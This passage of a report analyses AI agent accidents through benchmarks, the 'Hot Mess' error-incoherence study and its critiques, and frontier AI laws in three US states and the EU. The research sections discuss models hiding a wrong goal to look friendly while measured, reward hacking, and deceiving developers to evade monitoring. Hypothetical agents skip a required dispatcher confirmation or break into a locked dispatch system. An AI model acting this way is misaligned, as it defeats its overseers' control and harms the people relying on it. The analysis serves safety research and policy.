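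Counting attempts captures near misses that incident databases leave out. But it treats every excessive action as equally serious, so an agent that needlessly restarts a healthy service looks as risky as one that tries to delete everything.

*Incident-Arena* (2026) has 20 human-made tasks. Agents commonly failed because their repairs did not last, they declared the work done too early, or they took unauthorized actions. Of these, only unauthorized actions are destructive in themselves, but declaring the work done too early can also do harm if engineers stop watching. *Incident-Arena* also cites ITBench-AA, a benchmark of business IT tasks on which Artificial Analysis and IBM Research found that frontier models scored below 50%. That score measures success, so many of the failures could have been harmless.

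*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) searches for ordinary, harmless requests that lead an agent operating a computer to do damage. It rates each run from 0 to 100, taking into account how far the damage spread and whether anyone could reverse it, and collects the runs that score 50 or more. This is a good way to find accidents before users do, but it can't show how often they happen, because the researchers deliberately look for bad cases. The highest scores mean that the harm was complete and clearly documented, not necessarily that it was enormous.

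None of these benchmarks tests an agent that controls a trading account or a power network. The closest they come to a financial accident is a wrong refund in τ-bench's simulated airline, which can't show how an error would spread through a market.

### Whether better models make reliability redundant

A critic could reply that measuring reliability will soon be unnecessary. A model that solves every task is perfectly consistent, and 100% confidence in its answers is always justified. If accuracy keeps rising, reliability will improve too, so researchers might as well work on capability.

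Rabanser and colleagues accept this argument but say it holds only at perfect accuracy, which current models are far from reaching on realistic tasks. Developers also keep giving agents harder work as the agents improve. Until accuracy is perfect, a deployer needs to know how an agent fails as well as how often.

In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues respond to a stronger version of the objection, that reliability stops mattering once accuracy is high enough. They think that agents working alone where the stakes are high would need between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy for this to be true, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course for that. They concede that reliability is improving slowly, and that extending the trend from their first results in a straight line would bring agents to 100% reliability in three years. But they don't expect the trend to stay linear,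 because they think the step from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

That expectation is a judgement, and their data can't settle it, because no agent in the tracker gets above 80% accuracy and the newest model they tested dates from May 2026. The critic is right that capability helps, as the correlation in the tracker shows. But at 99.9% accuracy, the fleet of 10,000 agents from the earlier example would still fail 500 of its 500,000 tasks every day. Accuracy would be the same whether those failures were misnamed folders or deleted drives, though the companies involved would be harmed far more by deleted drives.

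## Experiments that separate inconsistent error from a consistent wrong result

An agent that keeps failing a task may make the same mistake every time or a different one in each run. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's error is consistent across runs and how much varies. They wanted to know whether very capable models will fail by consistently pursuing a goal nobody intended, or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. They compare the hot mess to an industrial accident, and in their blog post about the study they give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but "gets distracted reading French poetry".

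The idea comes from a blog post by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), one of the study's authors. He argued that people who fear a superintelligent system relentlessly pursuing one goal assume it would be "supercoherent", although humans are intelligent and often behave incoherently. The 2026 study concludes that AI systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. The experiments support only part of this forecast about what share of failures will be accidents.

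### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Suppose the switching agent reads the same list of orders 30 times. If it misreads the time zone in every run, its error is all bias, the statistical term for the gap between the average result and the correct one. If it misreads the time zone in only some of the runs, part of its error is variance, which measures how far single results scatter around their average. The two add up:

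*error = bias² + variance*

Error-incoherence is the share that comes from variance:

*error-incoherence = variance ÷ error*

It is 0 if the model makes the same error in every run, and 1 if its average result is correct and its errors come only from variation between runs.

If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, an agent that passes a test in 60% of its runs has an average result of 0.6, while the correct result is 1.

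- Error: 40% of the runs miss the correct result by 1, so the error is 0.4 × 1² = 0.40.
- Bias squared: (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16.
- Variance: 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.
- Error-incoherence: 0.24 ÷ 0.40 = 0.6.

On any pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence (variance divided by error) equals the success rate. If the success rate is *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*) and the error is 1 − *p*, so the ratio is *p*. An agent that passes 99 times out of 100 therefore has an error-incoherence of 0.99, and one that passes once in 100 has 0.01.

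For a group of tests, the researchers divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors. The result then depends on how the failures are spread over the tests.

| Results on 100 tests | Average success rate | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Passes every test 60% of the time | 60% | 0.6 |
| Always passes 50 tests and passes the other 50 only 20% of the time | 60% | 0.2 |
| Always passes 60 tests and always fails 40 | 60% | 0 |
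| Passes every test 90% of the time | 90% | 0.9 |

This calculation gives the most weight to the tests an agent fails most often, so error-incoherence cannot exceed the average success rate. The Princeton group's measure, outcome consistency, also depends on how failures are spread, but consistent success receives the top score, whereas error-incoherence measures only the errors.

### The tests and their results

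Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were frontier models in summer 2025, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They collected at least 30 samples for each question or task:

- GPQA and MMLU: multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge. Each model answered every question three times with each of ten different sets of example questions.
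- SWE-bench Verified: 500 tasks in which an agent repairs faults in real software. Unit tests, which are small programs that each check one piece of the code, decide what it got right.
- Safety questions: for example, whether the model would accept being disconnected or having its training goals changed.
- A synthetic optimiser: small models that the researchers trained to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function.

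SWE-bench uses the pass-or-fail calculation for each unit test. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers asked the frontier models for the probability of each option and split the error in a different way:

*average cross-entropy error = D(correct answer ‖ average answer) + average of D(average answer ‖ single answer)*

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term corresponds to bias squared and the second to variance. Results were similar with the Brier score, which uses squared distances between probabilities.

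The researchers' "most robust finding" was that error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning and the number of actions, on every task and for every frontier model. Questions that need long reasoning are harder, so they also compared runs of the same question. They split the GPQA answers to each question at the median reasoning length, and the SWE-bench runs of each task at the median number of actions. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half.

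Model size had no consistent effect on error-incoherence. On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend is noisy. Error-incoherence also tended to rise with size for Gemma 3 models on the hardest questions, but not for Llama 3 models on MMLU. In the synthetic task, bias fell faster than variance as model size increased. Hägele and colleagues interpret this as models learning the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably.

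They also reuse Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 survey, in which five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent. With so few raters, the survey is evidence of little more than people's impressions.

Giving models a larger reasoning budget through the provider's settings made their errors slightly more consistent, except for Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced inconsistency much more. In the example with a success rate of 0.6, averaging four independent runs would leave squared bias at 0.16 and cut the variance from 0.24 to 0.06, so error-incoherence would fall from 0.6 to about 0.27. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini on GPQA and saw the variance fall as expected. They note that averaging is impractical for an agent that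 takes irreversible actions.

### What the scoring alone would produce

Because a single test's error-incoherence equals its success rate, some of these results could follow from arithmetic and be weak evidence about the models. The effect of averaging does follow from arithmetic, because the average of *n* independent answers has the same bias as a single answer and one *n*th of the variance, whatever system produced the answers.

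The rise in error-incoherence with model size on hard questions is also doubtful. Larger Qwen3 models improved fastest on the hardest questions, and a higher success rate tends to push error-incoherence up. The multiple-choice measures don't exactly equal the success rate, but they also tend to rise with it. Suppose a model picks one of four options in each run, is right with probability *p*, and spreads its wrong picks evenly over the other three options. The Brier version for one question is then (1 + 2*p*) ÷ 3. If the model improves from *p* = 0.3 to *p* = 0.6, this value rises from 0.53 to 0.73, even though the wrong picks are as scattered as before.

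Scoring can't explain the result on easy questions so simply. If larger models had just made every error less often, their error-incoherence would have risen, but it fell. Their remaining errors were probably concentrated on questions they missed nearly every time. The researchers assumed that every answer key was correct, but some of those questions may have had a wrong one.

The effect of length is also the opposite of what the arithmetic would predict. Models were less accurate on questions with longer reasoning, and agents failed more unit tests on tasks that took more actions. Lower success should have reduced error-incoherence, but it increased. o3-mini may be an exception, because it fully solved more tasks when it took more actions, so its rising success could account for part of its increase in error-incoherence.

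A mistake that a model repeats in every run is bias, so more mistakes don't necessarily mean that variance makes up a larger share of the error. One commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, treated all mistakes as variance when arguing that the effect of length is trivial because models make more mistakes on harder tasks.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* makes a better objection to comparing long and short answers to the same question. Short plausible arguments may exist for only one or two of the options, while long ones can justify more of them. Longer answers would then be less consistent because of the questions, whichever model answered them. This could well explain part of the GPQA result. It applies less clearly to SWE-bench, where a unit test has only two outcomes and the longer runs were still much less consistent.

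Hägele and colleagues suggest that variance builds up over a long sequence of steps unless something corrects it, as in the calculation of errors that compound over long tasks. They did not test this explanation. A simpler possibility is that models reason longest when several answers seem about equally good. This uncertainty would then cause both the long reasoning and the variance.

### Steady errors without a wrong goal

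Bias includes every consistent error, whatever its cause, but the study treats failures dominated by bias as "systematic misalignment", in which a model consistently pursues the wrong objective. A model with a fixed false belief that every timestamp is in UTC, for example, makes the same mistake in every run while trying to do exactly what its user asked. The table applies the report's three questions to the switching agent.

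| What the agent does over many runs | Error-incoherence | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Misreads the time zone every time | 0 | Accident |
| Misreads the time zone in half the runs | 0.5 | Accident |
| Notes that a dispatcher must confirm, and always cancels without asking | 0 | Misalignment |
| Notes the same rule, and cancels without asking in half the runs | 0.5 | Misalignment |

Error-incoherence depends only on results, so it is the same for the accident and the misalignment in each pair. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to look at what the agent represented before it acted.

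RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, made a related criticism of the synthetic optimiser experiment, arguing that the smaller models missed the target because they couldn't follow the right path, not because they were inclined to go somewhere else. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the distinction confused him, since a lack of ability can cause a tendency to behave in a certain way. That is true, but the distinction still matters for accidents. A model that lacks an ability may need better training data or a simpler task, and neither would fix a model that has the ability but uses it for something else.

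The optimiser experiment has another weakness as evidence about inconsistent agents. The researchers set the models to choose their most likely output at every step, so each starting point always led to the same path. The variance must therefore have come from differences among the 4,096 starting points, not from repeated attempts at one task.

Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, argues that the study overlooks models that give consistent answers while gradually drifting from the facts. On a test with a known correct answer, the study's method would register such a model's errors as bias, but it couldn't distinguish them from errors caused by a wrong goal. The method can't be used where nobody has defined a correct answer, as in much office work. Kinne founded a company with a method for detecting this drift, so she has an interest in the problem seeming important.

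*The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes three possible causes of inconsistent errors: the agent loses track of something it read earlier, never looks for information it needs, or has the information and acts badly anyway. The post proposes testing for lost information by repeating it just before the decision, and for missing information by giving the agent a way to ask for it. If the agent still does harm after both changes, its values are the more likely cause. Nobody seems to have run these tests on the study's data. They would be more useful than error-incoherence for a case like PocketOS, where it is unclear whether the agent lost track of the rule against destructive commands or overrode it.

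Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts, which are how far a model departs on average from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what the developers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, so the study gave models little opportunity to show a wrong goal. They expect the second part to dominate the error as models improve if developers train on a badly chosen objective. They therefore call for more research on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

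### The dispute about future systems

In his post, RobertM also objected that error-incoherence does not measure how large the error is. He imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asked why its high incoherence should reassure anyone. Sohl-Dickstein answered that this would be a much better position, because the model's unintended behaviour would not serve the same goal across runs. He also argued that measured trends are likely to predict the failures of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments.

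Both points are reasonable, but RobertM's matters more for accidents. Suppose one agent makes 10 destructive errors per million tasks, all random, and another makes 1,000, half of them random. The second agent's errors are less inconsistent overall, but it causes 50 times as many random accidents.

They also disagree about a model that deliberately hides a wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein said its failures would count as bias, because it would consistently cause outcomes its developers did not want. In a separate exchange, RobertM wrote that such a model could look "friendly while you're measuring" it. The measured errors would then be ordinary mistakes, and their scatter would not be evidence about the hidden goal.

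David Johnston, another commenter, gave the best defence of the study's reasoning. He argued that a very capable system with a wrong goal should know the best way to pursue it and do so repeatedly, so its failures should be consistent. Scattered failures are therefore some evidence that they don't come from such a system. Johnston still considered the study "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming. That seems about right, because the models had no obvious reason to scheme in these tests.

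The authors conceded part of the criticism. One of them wrote that "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for a blog post that he called sloppy in parts, but defended the paper. The revised versions use "error-incoherence", while the abstract in the ICLR 2026 listing still uses "incoherence". The revised abstract keeps the forecast about industrial accidents.

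### Evidence from other agents

There seems to be no published replication with newer models, but several studies from 2026 bear on parts of the result. *ARIA* (2026) describes an agent that tests the entertainment and navigation systems in cars. Its developers ran six scenarios five times each with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Scenarios with one to three navigation steps always ended the same way, while those with more than seven were less stable. Repeated runs never produced contradictory verdicts, and most of the variation came from runs that stopped with an error before reaching a verdict. This agrees with the effect of length, but the test was very small.

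*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) examines repeated runs by 11 families of frontier models. Agents tended to take the same wrong path on tasks they always failed. Their choice of tools varied most on tasks they sometimes solved, where failing runs drifted gradually away from the approach that successful runs shared. So agents fail both consistently and inconsistently, and the consistent failures may reflect a missing ability.

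Other evidence points towards consistent errors. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on many versions of the same mathematical problem with different numbers. The failures were concentrated on a few of the numbers and recurred when the model tried again. Hägele and colleagues similarly found that, on easy questions, larger models' errors were more consistent than smaller models' errors. Much of the work companies give agents is routine, and the agents nearly always get it right, so the rare accidents in that work may be more repeatable than the phrase "hot mess" suggests.

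### How the two kinds of error affect safeguards

For someone deploying an agent, the distinction between consistent and inconsistent error is most useful for choosing safeguards. Suppose the switching agent misreads 10% of lists at random. The utility could have it draw up the cancellations three times and go ahead only if all three versions agree. If the misreadings are independent, all three will be wrong for only one list in 1,000. But if the agent always misreads one particular format, and 10% of lists use that format, all three versions will make the same mistake on those lists, and the utility will still cancel live orders from one list in ten.

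Consistent errors are easier to find before deployment because a single test with the right list can reveal them. But an engineer who doesn't think of that list may never see the error, however often they repeat the other tests. Consistent errors are also more likely to cause common-mode failure, for example when several utilities run the same model and receive lists in the same format.

Hägele and colleagues' results make it reasonable to plan for failures that no stable goal would explain, especially when agents work on long tasks. The results don't show that such failures will outnumber misaligned ones. The researchers also did not measure harm, and a wrong answer to a science question or a failed unit test on a copy of some software does no damage.

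## What frontier AI laws and company policies cover

Three US states and the European Union now give developers of frontier models legal duties about very large harms. The state laws cover a harm only if a model causes it in one of a few listed ways, which don't include ordinary error. So they probably wouldn't cover a blackout that starts when an agent misreads a time zone, however much it cost. EU law is broader, though it is unclear how far its duties extend to accidents.

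### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, as a stricter version of the same law. According to the Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, Newsom convened a working group after the veto, and it recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. SB 53 is an attempt to put those recommendations into law.

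*California SB 53* (2025), archived in full by AGORA, defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million counts as a large frontier developer and must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its own internal use of its models. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation.

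Nearly all of these duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. A developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, must create a foreseeable and material risk of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must also come from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of the following:

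- (A) It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- (B) It acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- (C) It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information publicly available elsewhere, from lawful federal government activity, and from harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not contribute materially to the harm. A developer whose model ran inside a utility's badly designed system could naturally cite the last exclusion. That argument would probably fail in the switching-order case, because the model's misreading started the blackout.

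The size requirement excludes some accidents that are very costly in total. If agents at 10,000 companies each deleted a database worth $200,000, the total loss would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come near $1 billion. The Act doesn't define "single incident", so if one faulty update caused all the deletions on the same morning, a lawyer could argue that they counted as one.

Financial accidents are also harder to bring under the Act because, although property includes intangible property, a fall in the value of equity doesn't count as damage or loss. If a trading agent's error cut the total value of shares by $50 billion, the shareholders' losses would not count, although the money that the agent's own firm lost on bad trades might.

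### The blackout, clause by clause

The $2 billion loss in the switching-order case is twice the minimum, so the question is whether the model did anything on the list.

Clause (A), on weapons, plainly doesn't apply.

Clause (B), on unsupervised crimes, applies only if the agent acted without meaningful oversight and its conduct was a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft. There may have been no meaningful oversight, because a supervisor told the agent to cancel expired orders but checked none of the cancellations. The agent committed none of the last four crimes. The Act doesn't define a cyberattack, but the word ordinarily suggests a hostile act, and the agent was using permissions the utility had given it.

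More victims wouldn't necessarily change this. If 60 hospital patients had died in the blackout, a person who had made the same mistake might be charged with involuntary manslaughter, which isn't on the list. Neither is negligent damage to property. The only property crimes listed are theft and extortion, so even deliberate destruction would have to qualify as a cyberattack to be covered. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a guide to the state laws by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, includes fraud in its paraphrase of the shared definition. The statutes list only theft by false pretense, though an honest mistake wouldn't be fraud anyway.

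Clause (C), on evading control, is harder to apply. On a narrow reading, a model evades control only if it gets around something meant to restrain it, for example by disabling a monitor or ignoring a command to stop. The switching agent did nothing like that. On a broad reading, the agent evaded its user's control because it did what the supervisor didn't want and nobody had a chance to stop it.

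Several parts of the Act give the broad reading some support. Its findings mention catastrophic risks from both "malicious uses and malfunctions", and it requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. A California State Assembly committee analysis also warned that a frontier model could "become autonomous and disrupt critical infrastructure".

The narrow reading still seems more likely to prevail. "Evading" is an odd word for a mistake, and the drafters used the wider phrase "loss of control" elsewhere in the Act. The examples in the findings are hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, none of which is an ordinary error. The broad reading would also make much of clause (B) pointless, because the legislature would have had little reason to name particular crimes if every harmful action that a user didn't want counted as evading control.

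Small changes to the case show that coverage depends heavily on what the agent did, rather than on what happened to the power supply. Each variation in the table assumes a $2 billion loss.

| What happens | Clause (B): unsupervised crime | Clause (C): evading control | Catastrophic risk under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads the time zone | No | Only on the broad reading | Probably not |
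| The agent notes that a dispatcher must confirm, and cancels without asking | Probably not | Arguable even on the narrow reading | Possibly |
| The agent breaks into a locked dispatch system to finish its task | Yes, as a cyberattack | Yes | Yes |
| A dismissed engineer plants false expiry times | Unclear, because the attacker is a person | Only on the broad reading | Unclear |

The first two variations can have identical effects, so whether the law applies could depend on a line in the agent's written reasoning. The definition also doesn't neatly cover misuse. In the last variation, a person attacks the utility by deceiving the model, but clause (B) is about attacks that the model carries out.

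### Would anyone have to report it?

A frontier developer has to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. According to AGORA's copy of the Act, four kinds of event qualify:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury. (Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training.)
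2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

In the switching-order case, no one accessed or altered the model's weights, and the agent deceived no one. The harm would count as a materialised catastrophic risk only if a court adopted the broad reading of "evading control". The blackout would not count as loss of control, because that category requires death or injury and the blackout caused neither.

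However, the Act doesn't define loss of control or set a minimum number of victims for it. If an agent's uncorrected error counts as loss of control, a developer might have to report the blackout because one person broke a leg in a dark stairwell. If nobody was hurt, the blackout might not be reportable even if it caused $2 billion in property losses. A cautious developer could report it anyway, and members of the public can also submit reports.

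The reporting system is therefore unlikely to supply the missing accident rate. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, but only in anonymised and aggregated form. The developer also has to know about an incident before it can report it. Under SB 53, "deploying" a model means making it available to others, so a utility that merely runs an agent isn't regulated and has no duty under the Act to tell the developer about an incident.

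Some of the Act's other provisions bear at least slightly on accidents. When a frontier developer releases a model, it must publish the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. The developer could use this to warn that the model isn't meant to operate live power equipment. But nothing requires it to publish how often the model makes destructive errors, and the ban on misleading statements covers only statements about catastrophic risk and the developer's compliance with its own framework.

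The Act's whistleblower rules have similar limits. They protect employees who assess the risk of critical safety incidents if those employees disclose a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who warned that a model kept misreading timestamps might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which the Act leaves in place.

### Two earlier texts that included negligence

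California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), came closer to covering accidents. Its definition of "critical harm" included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model acting with limited human oversight. The model's conduct had to be something that would be a crime if a human did it, but any crime in the state's Penal Code that "requires intent, recklessness, or gross negligence" counted.

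Recklessness usually means seeing a serious risk and taking it anyway. Gross negligence can include failing to notice a risk that almost anyone would have noticed, which is much closer to an agent's mistake. If the 60 patients had died, the blackout might have qualified by comparison with involuntary manslaughter, but a court would first have had to decide how careless the agent was by human standards. Misreading one heading is an ordinary slip, but cancelling several dozen live orders without checking any of them might be more serious.

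The original blackout is a harder case because nobody died. A grossly negligent act that damages only property often isn't a crime, so SB 1047 might not have covered the blackout by comparing the AI agent with a human offender. But the bill also covered "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity, and a regional blackout costing four times the $500 million minimum would have been a good candidate.

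The bill would also have imposed stronger duties on developers, requiring them to assess whether a model was reasonably capable of causing a critical harm, take reasonable care to prevent it, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Developers would also have had to be able to shut their models down, and to consider whether this safety measure could cause an accident by disrupting critical infrastructure.

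New York briefly adopted a similar test. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, became law on 19 December 2025, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). As first signed, it covered at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". That wording is more favorable to victims of a financial accident than California's, because it includes money and doesn't exclude equity.

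The first RAISE Act covered a harm only if it involved a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it. The act had no category for other grave harms, so it would probably have covered a deadly blackout caused by gross negligence but not the original blackout.

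Its reporting duty was also wider. A "safety incident" could include a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user", or a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The incident had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody had to be hurt. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident. A near miss in which an agent cancelled live orders and a dispatcher restored them in time might have qualified.

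MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes how Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version after agreeing with the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, that the legislature would then amend it. She had reportedly threatened either to replace the whole text with California's law or to veto it. The amendment became law on 27 March 2026, according to LegiPlex's *New York 2025-2026 Regular Session* (2026).

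### The shared state definition

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026) repealed the original article and replaced it with one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new article uses California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, including the list of four crimes and the exclusion of equity. It drops the duty not to release a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also lowers the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

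Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definitions. They seem to have caused little controversy, since the bill passed the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

| Law | Minimum harm | Crimes that count when a model acts unsupervised | Other categories |
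|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties or $500 million | Any Penal Code crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, other grave harms |
| RAISE Act as first signed | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | Any penal law crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Weapons |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, SB 315 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | Murder, assault, extortion, theft | Weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks, evading control |

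California's definition is broader than the first RAISE Act's in that it requires about half as many casualties and also covers models that evade control. For accidents, though, the most important difference is that it leaves out gross negligence, because an agent's mistake is much more likely to count as carelessness than as murder or theft.

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires independent audits. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with its framework and transparency duties. An auditor who noticed that a model often deleted the wrong files would have no clear duty to report it, because the framework only has to cover catastrophic risks. The auditor's review of internal controls might still find weaknesses that also lead to accidents.

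New York has more flexibility because its new oversight office can make rules and consider further reporting requirements that would "facilitate safety and transparency". The office is within the Department of Financial Services, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It might use this power to ask developers about serious accidents that fall outside the definition. A developer could object that such a rule goes beyond the law's purpose, and the text doesn't clearly settle whether it would.

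Starting in 2028, New York's office must also issue annual reports that recommend any changes to the law it thinks necessary, and Illinois has a similar requirement from 2029. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions that determine which models and developers the Act covers every year. It doesn't have to review the definition of catastrophic risk, so adding accidents to that definition would be up to the legislature.

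### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. It presumes that a model is capable enough to fall into this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. The Act defines systemic risks by their effects on the market, public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society, and has no list of crimes.

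One of the Act's recitals (explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles) gives major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors as examples of systemic risk. It also lists a model's reliability, autonomy and access to tools as factors that influence the risk. A regional blackout caused by an unreliable agent fits this description well.

The binding definition is less certain to include it. A systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and a developer could argue that misreading a time zone shows a lack of capability. A regulator could answer that utilities let an agent handle live switching orders only because it is so capable, and that many utilities may use the same model. The regulator's argument seems stronger, since the recital would make little sense if errors could never count.

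The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, is more specific. It names four systemic risks that every signatory with such a model has to assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Accidents aren't among the four risks the Code names. The Code defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which isn't what went wrong at the utility. But signatories must also follow a process for identifying other systemic risks, including risks to public safety. A developer that took the recital seriously would at least have to consider whether its model could cause a major accident, though it could then conclude that the risk isn't systemic. The process therefore guarantees accidents much less attention than the four named risks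 get.

The EU's reporting rules cover the blackout more clearly. They define a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of several harms, including a person's death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment. A blackout might not be irreversible, since the power comes back, but $2 billion in property losses is surely serious harm to property. The definition doesn't require anyone to show that the agent committed a crime or evaded anyone's control.

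The AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report relevant information about them. Its separate rules for high-risk systems, including some used in critical infrastructure, also put duties on others besides the model's developer.

### Company safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks of their own before any of these state laws took effect. They set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describe the precautions that the company will take when a model reaches one. The 2025 versions used these categories:

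| Company and framework | Categories with thresholds | Threshold for accidental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI research and development | None |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | None |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and development; instrumental reasoning that could undermine human control | None |

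The companies revise these documents often, so their categories may have changed since. OpenAI's framework also set a higher threshold for severe harm than the state laws do. It required thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, so the $2 billion blackout would fall far below it.

These thresholds depend on a model's capabilities, so a model wouldn't reach one by deleting the wrong database once in every 10,000 tasks, even if millions of people used it. Some of the precautions could still prevent accidents. For example, a company that monitors its agents for signs of sabotage may also notice one that is about to delete live data by mistake. But the frameworks don't require anyone to measure how often agents make such mistakes or to set a limit on them.

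State law gives companies little reason to add such a limit. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty, so a voluntary promise about accidents in the framework might become enforceable. Or it might have no legal effect, because the Act defines a frontier AI framework as a set of protocols for *catastrophic* risks. A company that wanted to be bound could put the promise in its contracts with deployers instead.

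### Voluntary federal measures

No comparable federal duty applies to frontier developers. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that lets the federal government examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before public release. Newsday (2026) reported that the examination concerns national security risks and is voluntary for developers. An agent's ability to attack a power network would presumably be relevant, but it is less clear that anyone would test whether the agent could black out a region by mistake.

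On 9 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework behind the order and objected to a confidential process. The framework was voluntary, as was the White House accord with AI companies later that month. Companies could use either to have their agents tested for destructive errors, but neither requires them to.

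## Accident rules in finance, electricity and product liability

Frontier laws might not need to cover an agent's mistakes if other laws already do. Brokers, power companies and manufacturers had duties to prevent accidents long before AI agents existed, and those duties usually apply whether a person, an ordinary program or an agent makes the mistake. The rules are strict for stock exchange trading and less complete for electricity, and they offer little protection for ordinary business data, such as the database PocketOS lost.

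### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

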